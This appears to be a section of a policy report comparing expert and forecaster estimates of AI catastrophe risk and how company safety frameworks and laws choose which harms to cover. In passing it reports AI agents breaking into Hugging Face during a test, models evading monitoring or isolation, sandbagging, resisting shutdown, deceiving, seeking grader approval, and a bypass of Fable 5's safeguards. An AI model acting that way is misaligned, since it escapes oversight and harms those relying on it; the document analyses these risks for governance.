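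Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short so that experts wouldn't fix on a particular number or policy. As a result, experts imagined different policies. One thought of mandatory tests before release and controls on computing power, while another thought of takedowns and labels for AI content. The drop from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not an estimate of what any actual law would achieve.

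Comparing these drops in percentage points is also misleading, since a risk that starts higher has further to fall. In proportion, the chance of a catastrophe falls by more than half for competition, about two-fifths for power centralisation and less than a third for environmental harm. This weakly suggests that the experts thought competition was easier to fix.

### Why the percentages can't be added up

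The seven highest figures in the table's first scenario can't be added to get an overall probability. They total about 124%, partly because a single disaster can count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition at once. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in his interview with Burnham for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

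Multiplying doesn't work either, because it assumes that the risks are independent. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 described the same possible event, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined chance, and their figures imply only that it is at least 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

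### What forecasters expect

Forecasting studies mostly give much lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made and debated predictions over five months. The median AI expert gave about a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 0.4%. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates from this tournament and a related study of a 0.01% to 0.35% chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030.

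Superforecasters have better forecasting records than most experts, but AI progress has surprised them too. The median superforecaster in the tournament expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the median AI expert expected it in 2030. AI models reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasters who expected slow progress may also have underestimated the risks.

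Later studies cover particular pathways. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts didn't expect AI to do this before 2030, but a model had already done it by the time the study came out.

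Even a 1.5% chance every year comes to only about 7% over five years. That figure includes accidents unrelated to AI, and its threshold of 100,000 deaths is a tenth of the one Saeri and colleagues used. So either their 21% for weapons and cyberattacks consists mostly of other harms, such as costly cybercrime, or their panel was much more pessimistic about pathogens.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-year project (LEAP) that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply. A 2026 round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks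 from AI*, included separate questions about mass deaths, losses from cybercrime and the decline of democracy in large economies. Answers to separate questions are harder to combine into a single ranking, but they avoid treating $100 billion and a million deaths as equivalent.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Different definitions explain much of the gap. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the one million deaths that Saeri and colleagues required. Their panel could also count financial losses or a collapse of democracy. They say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms, a loose standard that even 2% and 20% would meet.

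The choice of average affects the results too. Saeri and colleagues report means, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians. If nine people answer 1% and one answers 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%. The response format may also have raised the estimates. An expert who had no idea and divided 100 points evenly among five levels would give catastrophe 20%, close to the panel's highest figures.

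Small differences in wording can change what a number means. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented forecasts of how many panellists would later choose a scenario as if they were the probability of that scenario. The institute corrected this after a critic pointed out the error. If every panellist thinks a scenario is 60% likely, all of them may choose it, so the share choosing it would be 100% even though they put its probability at 60%.

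The rest of the gap probably comes from who answered. Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves, which tends to attract worried people, and 79% of their panel came from Europe or North America. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But the head of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that the two groups have so far been "relatively aligned" on AI's biological and cyber risks.

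The lower estimates could still be wrong. The Delphi panel finished before the agents' attack on Hugging Face and the 2026 jump in AI's cyber skills, so its members might give different answers now.

### The fear AI leaders name in private

AI company leaders agree with one another far more than the experts do. Axios reported in July 2026 that it privately asks almost every AI leader which AI risk worries them most, and that nearly all name a pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. Nearly three quarters of the experts left the whole category of weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

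Axios cites the Delphi study's 12% figure for weapons, notes that it assumes safeguards are in place, and says the category includes biological weapons. The category also includes malware and autonomous weapons, so 12% isn't the chance of an engineered pandemic. Axios calls the pathogen scenario plausible but not likely. The leaders were asked what worries them most, and a pandemic could reasonably top that list because of how many people it would kill.

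In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also among those who signed an open letter calling for laws to prevent AI-made bioweapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. Their agreement deserves some weight, because they see unreleased models and the results of biological tests. But they are a small group who hear the same briefings, and Axios doesn't say how many it asked. It is also easier for chief executives to warn about pathogens, where someone else would be to blame, than about power centralisation, the experts' second-ranked concern, because AI company leaders are among the people best placed to gain from it.

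### Severity, tractability and neglect

A risk can deserve priority because it is severe, tractable (extra work would reduce it a lot) or neglected. The biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu bases her argument on severity in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). She says that people keep failing to predict what AI will be able to do, so it is worth trying to prevent the worst cases even without knowing when they might happen.

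Severity alone doesn't show where extra money would prevent the most harm. Suppose one pathway has an expected harm of $100 billion a year, and $10 million of extra work would reduce it by 0.01%, or $10 million a year. If spending the same amount on another pathway would cut a $10 billion annual harm by 1%, it would save $100 million a year, so the smaller problem would be the better choice.

Neglect matters because people usually take the cheapest and most effective measures first, so more of these measures remain where few people have worked. But a problem may also be neglected because nobody knows how to solve it. Saeri and colleagues asked about severity, but not about which measures would work or what they would cost. Some experts still considered more than severity when choosing their top concerns. One picked the loss of human agency because they expected it to be highly neglected,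 and another left out privacy breaches because they expected companies and governments to deal with them. This may help explain why overreliance ranked so much higher as a top concern than it did by severity.

The risk from biological weapons is fairly tractable. In the 2025 forecasting study, the median expert thought that safeguards on AI models combined with mandatory DNA-synthesis screening would reduce the yearly risk of a large epidemic from 1.5% to 0.4%, almost its original level. The subject is less neglected now that the heads of rival AI companies are campaigning on it. Cybersecurity already has a large industry, but much of it serves customers who can pay, so a small clinic with old equipment may be neglected even if the pathway as a whole is not.

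Power centralisation ranks near the top for both severity and concern. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. If that is right, the risk will stay neglected unless people outside those organisations work on it. They will have more influence before governments and companies automate the jobs in which workers can refuse to cooperate.

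## How companies and laws choose which pathways to cover

Many of the largest AI companies have written policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for, set thresholds and describe the safeguards each threshold requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such a policy, starting with Anthropic in September 2023. The European Union, California and New York have since written their own lists. If a pathway is missing from all of these lists, companies don't have to check for it before releasing a model.

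### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an unusually explicit rule for what goes on the list. OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
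3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new:** without frontier AI, and with tools like those of 2021, the same people could not cause the harm on that scale or at that cost.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure can remedy it.

Three capabilities met OpenAI's criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI doesn't score whole pathways against these criteria, but the evidence on each pathway suggests roughly the following answers.

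| Pathway | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instant or irremediable | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracked |
| Cyber | Yes | Yes | Only the largest attacks | For less skilled attackers | Some attacks | Tracked |
| Loss of control | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Self-improvement tracked, other parts under research |
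| Economic | Yes | Not before release | Possibly | Arguably | Mostly not | No category |
| Political | Yes | No | If enough people die or lose money | Yes | Possibly | No category |
| Epistemic | Yes | Persuasion only | Doubtful | Partly | Mostly not | Persuasion removed |

Cyber meets the damage threshold less clearly than its place on the list suggests, since even the $100 billion worm that Halstead and Righetti considered would fall short of "hundreds of billions". But OpenAI has another reason to track it. A model that is good at hacking and can work unaided might get past the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

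The economic pathway mainly fails the fifth criterion, because job losses build up slowly and governments can compensate people for them. The political pathway fails the second, since nobody has a test for whether a model would help someone seize power. It could also fail the third, because OpenAI measures severity by deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a bloodless coup that permanently ended a democracy might not qualify.

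Measurability is an odd requirement to include with the other four because it depends on which tests researchers have built so far, not on how bad the harm would be. OpenAI partly makes up for this with "research categories" for capabilities that might qualify later. These include a model's ability to work unaided for long periods, deliberately underperform in tests, undermine safeguards, and copy itself while resisting shutdown. Nuclear and radiological weapons are also research categories, partly because OpenAI can't fully study them without classified information. But OpenAI has no research category for mass unemployment or the seizure of power, so it has made no commitment here to develop tests for them.

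The fixed date of 2021 in the fourth criterion helps catch increases in risk that build up over several models. If each new model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by one percentage point, every model looks almost harmless compared with its predecessor, but after ten models the chance has risen by ten points. A fixed baseline also gets harder to test against every year, as fewer people are used to working without AI.

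### A model above the highest threshold

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each tracked capability. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, and the safeguards must then be in place during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

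OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026 when it concluded that its Astra model might already be Critical, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the cyber threshold, making it the first model to do so.

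The August announcement shows how much a company can do in response to a risk on its list. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring, which uses about 20% more computing, for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Constantin reports that this monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had underestimated the model's capabilities.

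In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further changes to how the company decides whether a model is safe. OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. These changes don't affect which harms OpenAI considers.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

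Anthropic focuses on a narrower class of disasters. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 2026, "catastrophic risk" refers to the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Two of the policy's four thresholds cover known and new chemical and biological weapons.

Another threshold covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A system reaches it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can act on its own and deceive people well enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do, so the same model could be below it as a customer-service chatbot and above it when helping to train its successor.

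The remaining threshold covers automated research. Anthropic is concerned about any field where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now it tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles or seems likely to double, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain from better algorithms and more computing power, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

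OpenAI also has a threshold for self-improvement, but its Critical level is much higher than Anthropic's. One way to reach it is for AI to cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. The twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is about enough for Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's, so a headline that a company has "crossed its threshold" means little without the definition.

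Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the February 2026 rewrite removed the references to cyber operations, along with radiological and nuclear risks, without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Cyber had only been a capability under "active assessment", never a formal category, so it is inaccurate to say, as people sometimes do, that Anthropic dropped its cyber category.

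Anthropic still treats cyber as dangerous. The separate framework it wrote to comply with California's law covers cyber risks. In a June proposal for regulation, Anthropic (2026) made offensive cyber operations one of four risks that developers should have to test for. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on November 30 the company delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Anthropic therefore has cyber safeguards, but its main policy has no cyber threshold that outsiders could use to judge the delay.

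Anthropic's thresholds also commit it to less than they once did. Earlier versions implied that the company would stop developing a model it couldn't make safe enough. Anthropic now argues that stopping alone could leave less careful rivals in the lead, so it presents many of the stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI's policy lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

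### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category until April 2025. It removed the category because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and because many of the problems need solutions across society. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now relies on other measures: it restricts the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigates influence operations, and describes how its models should behave in its Model Spec.

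Fortune (2025) reports that several experts praised the clearer categories in OpenAI's new framework, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that "key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded".

The Model Spec is a weak substitute for a threshold, because a threshold can delay a release until safeguards are ready, while OpenAI can release a model that falls short of the Spec's values. OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, two of which, honesty and human agency, bear directly on manipulation. But the company said its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

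Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The persuasion experiments show that researchers can measure persuasion, but not that a persuasive model would do damage on the scale either company has in mind, so they don't settle which company is right.

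| Pathway | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Help for novices with known weapons; help for experts with new ones, or full automation | Help with known weapons; replacing scarce experts for new ones | Significant help for attackers with low to medium resources |
| Cyber | Automated attacks; unaided attacks on well-protected systems | No threshold | Significant help with high-impact attacks |
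| Loss of control | AI self-improvement | Sabotage in high-stakes settings; automated AI research | Faster or automated AI research; exploratory work on misalignment |
| Economic | None | None | None |
| Political | None | Only through automated research | None |
| Epistemic | None since 2025 | None | Harmful manipulation |

### The EU's four risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. It names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

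Developers must also look for other systemic risks. To count as systemic, a risk has to arise from the abilities of the most capable models, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products built on a model. The case for calling a risk systemic is stronger if the harm could grow with a model's capability or number of users, arrive faster than people can respond, set off other harms, or be hard to reverse, or if a few people or events could trigger it.

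OpenAI requires a risk to meet all of its criteria, but the EU doesn't require a risk to have all of its further traits. Job losses could therefore qualify under the EU's approach without being sudden, since they would grow with AI's capability and use and could be hard to reverse. A concentration of power would fit the EU's traits even better. The Code includes economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power among the subjects developers should consider.

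In practice, the developer carries out the Code's open-ended search for other risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the Code and with California's law, covers only the four named risks, so the search has so far added nothing to OpenAI's list. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

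Because manipulation is one of the named risks, OpenAI had to write about it a year after removing persuasion from its own policy. But OpenAI sets no levels for manipulation like those it has for the other three risks. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is reasonable for propaganda, since testing a model can't show whether a campaign will find an audience. Monitoring is much less reassuring if the company slants its chatbot's answers, since it would be monitoring itself.

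### Death and damage limits in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by numbers. A model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
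- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with harm thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

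| Source | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No number | No number |

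A chemical attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as catastrophic under California's SB 53 but not as severe under OpenAI's own definition. Because of this difference, both companies keep a second document for legal purposes. The lower limits don't make SB 53 much stricter about releases, because the law mostly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and doesn't forbid releases above some level of risk.

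The wording of the definition excludes more harms than its numerical thresholds do. If criminals used a model for 2,000 separate ransomware attacks that each cost $1 million, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion threshold. The clause on cyberattacks also requires that nobody was meaningfully supervising the model. People chose the targets in the ARTEX campaigns and stepped in when needed, so a similar attack might not count even if it did far more than $1 billion of damage. A million people losing their jobs over five years would not count either, because it is not a single incident and does not involve any of the three kinds of conduct.

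### Why the lists look alike

All of these lists mainly cover harms that happen suddenly, could be traced to one model, and can be tested for in advance by a developer. Biological weapons and some form of lost control appear on every list, and cyberattacks appear on all except the one in Anthropic's main policy. Manipulation appears on some, but nobody has set a threshold for economic harm.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the lists were not developed independently. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on a Meta policy, and Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The companies' early choices about what to test have therefore shaped the laws' testing requirements.

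There are good reasons to keep the lists short. A threshold is useful only if the developer can tell when a model has reached it and can act on it. No test before release could show that an insurance company will stop hiring clerks in three years, and governments control most of the useful remedies for job losses. A long list can also distract from the worst dangers. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention proportionate to their size. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

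Harms that companies measure attract more resources. A listed harm can lead a company to stop a training run or use a fifth more computing power, while an unlisted one leads only to research. Companies then build better tests for the harms they already track, which makes those harms look even more suitable for tracking. Experts in the Delphi study ranked power centralisation as their second-highest concern, but no team at these companies has to show that a model is safe in that respect before release.

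The argument for short lists is convincing for job losses but not for the political pathway, parts of which a developer can control better than anyone else. A developer decides which of its staff can use a model without safeguards, and it can check whether someone has trained a hidden loyalty into the model. Anthropic comes close to accepting this. It plans to log all its critical AI development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. For models that reach its automated-research threshold, it also recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that would stop even a chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use, but it doesn't promise to adopt them on its own. A company could adopt these controls without inventing a new test of its models, since an auditor can check who has access and whether anyone can use that access without a second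 person's approval.

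## Aiming rules at pathways, models, uses or developers

A rule meant to reduce harm from AI can apply to a step in a pathway, a model, how people use it, or the company that develops it. The choice determines who has to act and how early. The table gives an example of each for one capability, the automated discovery of software flaws.

| Target | Who has to act | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Whoever controls a step, such as a software maker or a hospital | Makers repair serious flaws within a set time, and hospitals install the repairs within days |
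| Model | Whoever offers a model with a given property | Only vetted users get a model that can exploit unknown flaws unaided |
| Use | The person or firm using the model | Nobody points a model at another organisation's network without permission |
| Developer | Any company above a given size | The company isolates its tests, monitors its agents and reports any break-in |

These rules would stop different attacks. The groups that used ARTEX ran it mostly on a cheap Chinese model, so a US rule restricting access to the best models would hardly have affected them. Fixing security flaws quickly protects a hospital whichever model the attacker uses. Breaking into networks is already a crime, so a rule on use mainly restrains law-abiding firms that might be careless with an agent. Of the four rules, only the one for developers clearly covers an attack like the one OpenAI's agents launched on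 Hugging Face during a test.

A law can also combine targets. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish what triggers a law from what the law requires. For example, a law could cover every company that has trained a very large model and regulate how those companies vet their staff.

### The case for acting on the model

A model that can find software flaws is useful to a criminal, a spy, a would-be dictator and an AI agent trying to escape its test environment. Restricting that one model makes several harms less likely. To get the same protection further along the pathways, every organisation with a network would have to do work of its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US firms at the frontier of AI, which are far easier to inspect than every hospital and water company.

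Rules that apply only once a model is in use can also come too late. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can do little about it, and they may be the people it deceives. Nobody can recall a model's weights after the public has downloaded them.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts this "upstream" approach with traditional safety engineering, which works "downstream". Engineers assess whether a self-driving car is safe on the roads, at the speed limits and in the weather it will meet. A general-purpose model has no such set of conditions, so its developer tests for abilities that could be dangerous in many settings, such as evading human control.

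### Whether safety is a property of the model

Much of this debate goes back to *AI safety is not a model property*, in which the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it.

Their main example is phishing. The email may only mention a close deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The attachment makes the email malicious, but the model never sees it, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all. They make a similar argument about biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist could likewise ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards.

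Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences at the places where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They would still have experts try to misuse new models, to warn defenders of what is coming rather than to certify the models as safe. They would prefer outsiders to do this testing, because a developer has little reason to look hard for a danger it can't fix. They also think misuse is easier to catch afterwards than to prevent request by request, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more than any single request.

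The essay is mainly about misuse, and it allows exceptions such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful however they are used. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the product or its setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. Despite their titles, the two positions differ mostly over how many exceptions there are.

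AI agents have since added to the exceptions. A model asked to write an email in 2024 received little besides the request, but an agent that runs a whole intrusion handles the stolen passwords and the victim's name. It so has much of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor thought a model would lack. Models also differed widely in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated attacks, which also suggests that some of an agent's safety depends on the model itself. The original argument is still strong where attackers and defenders would ask for exactly the same thing, as they often do when looking for software flaws.

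An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, raises the different objection that a safeguard can reduce a hazard without reducing harm, because harm comes from many parts of a system interacting. After Hurricane Katrina killed nearly 1,400 people, the authorities saw the broken levee as the hazard and built a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

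Similarly, if one company's filter sends criminals to a rival's AI model, the first model poses less of a hazard, but people lose just as much money. The essay recommends starting from the harm and working back to the places where someone could prevent it. It also recommends that governments involve people outside AI companies in deciding where to intervene, since many of those with the relevant knowledge work elsewhere.

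The advice is sound for harms people already understand, but working backwards from known harms can't reveal ones nobody has thought of. A company that waited for proof of reduced harm might also never fix an obvious hazard. New Orleans needed stronger levees as well as better public services.

### The US order against two Claude models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees in the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls altogether on June 30, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

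According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited two legal grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports with an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

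Both legal steps were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The department could argue that access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model by training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review considers that argument a stretch, because the user never sees the weights or the code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

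Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it understood the real concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its description is right, the case illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point well, since a defender would make the same request every day.

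Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department whether only these models had the ability and whether it had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was made without formal testing or an agreed threshold.

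The order shows how fast a government can act on a model. It had to reach only one company, and two models were out of use worldwide within hours. But the stated worry was about a few foreign agencies, and the people who lost access included defenders using the models to repair software. Attackers could still use any other model with the same capabilities. Most of these problems arose because the order named two products without a published test, so they are weaker objections to a rule that covers every model above a stated level of capability. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. The settlement also shifted the target from the models to their developer, because Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

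### Computing power as a threshold

A rule about models has to specify which models it covers. The most common proposal is to count the arithmetic operations used in training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Running 20,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that total in about 58 days.

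Compute has advantages as a regulatory trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and for years models trained with more compute were generally more capable. But no research had found that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. Legislators chose that threshold to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

Ball and Ramakrishnan explain how the link between compute and ability then weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It performed better with more time to reason, and that extra computing happens after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large one.

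Even counting the operations is difficult. A regulator has to decide whether to include the compute that produced artificial training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. If a model goes on learning after release, its training never ends. Companies could exploit any unclear rule to keep a model just under the threshold. The threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, ordinary firms will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train models that are far from the frontier, and regulators with few technical staff will have to supervise them all.

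Recent evidence from Anthropic weakens the case for compute thresholds more than anything available in 2025 did. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of those models advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their compute had usually been too high, so a regulator relying on those estimates could have believed that the threshold was working.

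The disclosure matters for existing law because California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The law covers any company that has trained a model above that threshold, but it requires a published report only when the model being released is itself above it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would therefore be exempt, including some of the most capable in the world. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway.

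OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower is better. Under his proposal, AI companies would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but points out that the measure leaves out later reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, gives the figures he uses for OpenAI's models, alongside Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores.

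| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A limit might also lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to seek its grader's approval. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores are hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the text used and on how each model splits it into pieces. He still finds the measure useful.

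Kaplan prefers a combination that includes scores from finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the company, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor. Tests of finished models are closer to what regulators care about, but if a dangerous result triggers burdensome duties, companies have an incentive to avoid them by testing less thoroughly.

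### Regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's size to decide whether the rules apply to it. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. Spending changes more slowly than training methods, legislators can follow it more easily, and a high threshold exempts start-ups.

US law often regulates banks and insurers as whole companies, because their products change quickly and mismanagement can quickly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, since a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. AI services are closer to banking, because their developers keep changing them and people keep finding new ways to attack them.

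Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an algorithm that lets another country build powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might also have one model that is a skilled agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Both could pass separate tests, even though someone using them together could do serious harm.

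A law aimed at companies also doesn't have to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. It could require companies to report at regular intervals on their models' major new abilities and dangerous tendencies, and again before any decision likely to add substantial risk, whatever they call that decision.

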